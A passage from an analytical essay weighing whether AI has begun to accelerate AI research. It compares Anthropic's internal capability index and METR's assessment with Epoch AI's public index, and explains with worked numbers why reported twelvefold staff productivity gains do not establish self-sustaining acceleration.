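Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In support of her reading, 1.9 is an average over a whole year, so if AI's contribution was growing, the pace in October was above the average and may well have exceeded 2. But the policy uses the *best* earlier rate as its baseline, whereas METR's baseline may have been unusually slow, and the confidence interval extends well below 2. On the published evidence, I think Anthropic was close to the threshold and could have been on either side of it. McCandlish promised that the company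 would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under the policy.

### Epoch AI's public index

The models that companies have released show little of the same acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its public index has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, the leading model on the index in September 2026, scored 167. That is 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 points a year, which is slightly above the trend but well below the 28 points a year that a doubling would require.

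Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had accelerated earlier. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the record for models without special training in reasoning rose from 128.8 to 135.8, or less than 10 points a year. Epoch AI fitted several trends to the overall data and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

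Progress can accelerate for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. People discovered the new training method behind reasoning models, and it worked very well for a while. METR mentions no particular discovery behind the acceleration of late 2025, but some of it could have had a similar cause.

Anthropic's index shows a doubling and Epoch AI's hardly any change, probably partly because they use different mixes of tests. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version may give more weight to agentic coding tasks. Models had improved especially quickly at these tasks, which are also the most useful for AI research. But even for these tasks, the evidence of acceleration from early 2026 was modest. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, as measured by METR, was slightly above the earlier trend at a 50% success rate, well within the margin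 of error, and on or slightly below the trend at 80%.

The rest of the difference may come from the models each index covers. Epoch AI can test only released models, and in late 2026 companies also had unreleased ones. The figure of 1.4 for a wider group of laboratories falls between the two results, since 1.4 times 14 points is about 20 points a year.

Researchers were also running out of tests hard enough to show whether progress had accelerated. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. An index with many tests that have become too easy for models would not show an acceleration, and one that keeps adding difficult tasks may have too little history to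 establish the earlier trend.

### A higher level or a rising rate

The writer Ramez Naam has argued that AI has brought a higher level of capability but not a faster rate of improvement. The data on public models can be read this way, as a single large step at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with progress at the usual rate before and after it. METR responds with data from unreleased models. thezvi, who had always doubted the single-step account, accepts that it was a valid reading of the public data but thinks the unreleased models' scores rule it out, because they keep climbing steeply after the step.

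In each of three simple illustrative paths, an index rises 15 points a year until October 2025 and then gains 28.5 points in the next 12 months, 1.9 times its earlier annual gain.

| What happened after October 2025 | Gain by April 2026 | Gain by October 2026 | Gain in the following year, if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 13.5 points just before April, otherwise 15 points a year | 21 | 28.5 | 15 |
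| A constant 28.5 points a year | 14.3 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| A rate that rises evenly from 15 to 42 points a year | 10.9 | 28.5 | 55.5 |

All three paths have the same average over the year, but they look completely different the next year. Scores from the middle of the year can distinguish them only if the scores are precise. In April, the constant-rate and rising-rate paths differ by about 3.4 points. Epoch AI's range for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is wider than that, at roughly 130 to 139, so one model's score cannot decide between the two paths, and even several models' scores might not.

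If Anthropic's index is sound, the internal models are good evidence against the first path. They are less useful for judging the other two because Models 2 to 4 finished training within about four months of one another, a short time in which to detect a change in a growth rate. METR's remark that some rates had recently increased further points towards the third path, but METR offered this as a possible reason for having underestimated the acceleration, not as a finding.

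If the pace of AI progress doubled and then stayed constant, that would still count as acceleration. Each year would bring as much progress as two years did before, which matters a great deal to anyone who has to prepare for more capable models. But the acceleration would not be self-sustaining, because the pace would have stopped rising after it doubled.

Even the third path would not be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which also requires the pace to keep rising when outside inputs stop growing. Anthropic's inputs never stopped growing. In the earlier example, growing compute contributed 0.5 to a total pace of 1.9. If the company's stock of chips had stopped growing in October 2026, the pace would soon have dropped to 1.4 times its old level, or lower if AI agents and experiments then had to compete for the same chips. The acceleration would be self-sustaining only if the pace then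 rose again as the models improved. Nobody has observed a frontier laboratory after its inputs stopped growing, so METR's assessment could not have established that the acceleration was self-sustaining, even if every page had been published.

Extrapolation does not fill this gap. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's data on the share of research that Claude leads and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-complete automation plausible by the end of that year. In a February 2026 METR note, Kwa described a model that predicts 99% automation of AI research around 2032. Neither forecast is based on an observed feedback loop. Todd's depends on a short trend continuing until automation is nearly complete, and a laboratory's last few tasks may be much harder to automate than the earlier ones.

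### Why a twelvefold gain does not reach the threshold

In informal Slack polls and interviews in October, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that self-sustaining acceleration would require the same uplift, but the match is a coincidence and does not show that Anthropic had reached the threshold.

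The twelvefold threshold, however, is specific to the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, at roughly 17% more research effort per point. A better model has to meet a higher threshold. If the internal model scored 10 points more than Opus 4.8, it would be 26 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the required uplift would be e^(26/6.5), or about 55-fold. A twelvefold gain over 26 points is only about 10% per point, barely above the 9% calculated for the earlier fourfold gain. The 10-point lead is an assumption, but any substantial lead would raise the threshold well above twelvefold.

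For the most recent step alone, The Indian Express reports that staff had claimed a gain half as large a few months earlier, when using Claude Mythos 5. A doubling of uplift between two models meets the threshold if the newer one is no more than about 4.5 points ahead, since e^(4.5/6.5) is about 2. At 28 points a year, the models would gain 4.5 points in roughly two months. So on this comparison the loop might have been close to the required strength, if the staff were right about their productivity and it made up the whole of research effort.

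Neither condition holds. Infobae reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because one person's improvement does not necessarily make a company faster. If human labour makes up a third of research effort, as in one estimate discussed earlier, a twelvefold gain in labour multiplies the total by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. Over the original 16 points, that is 5% per point, less than a third of the threshold.
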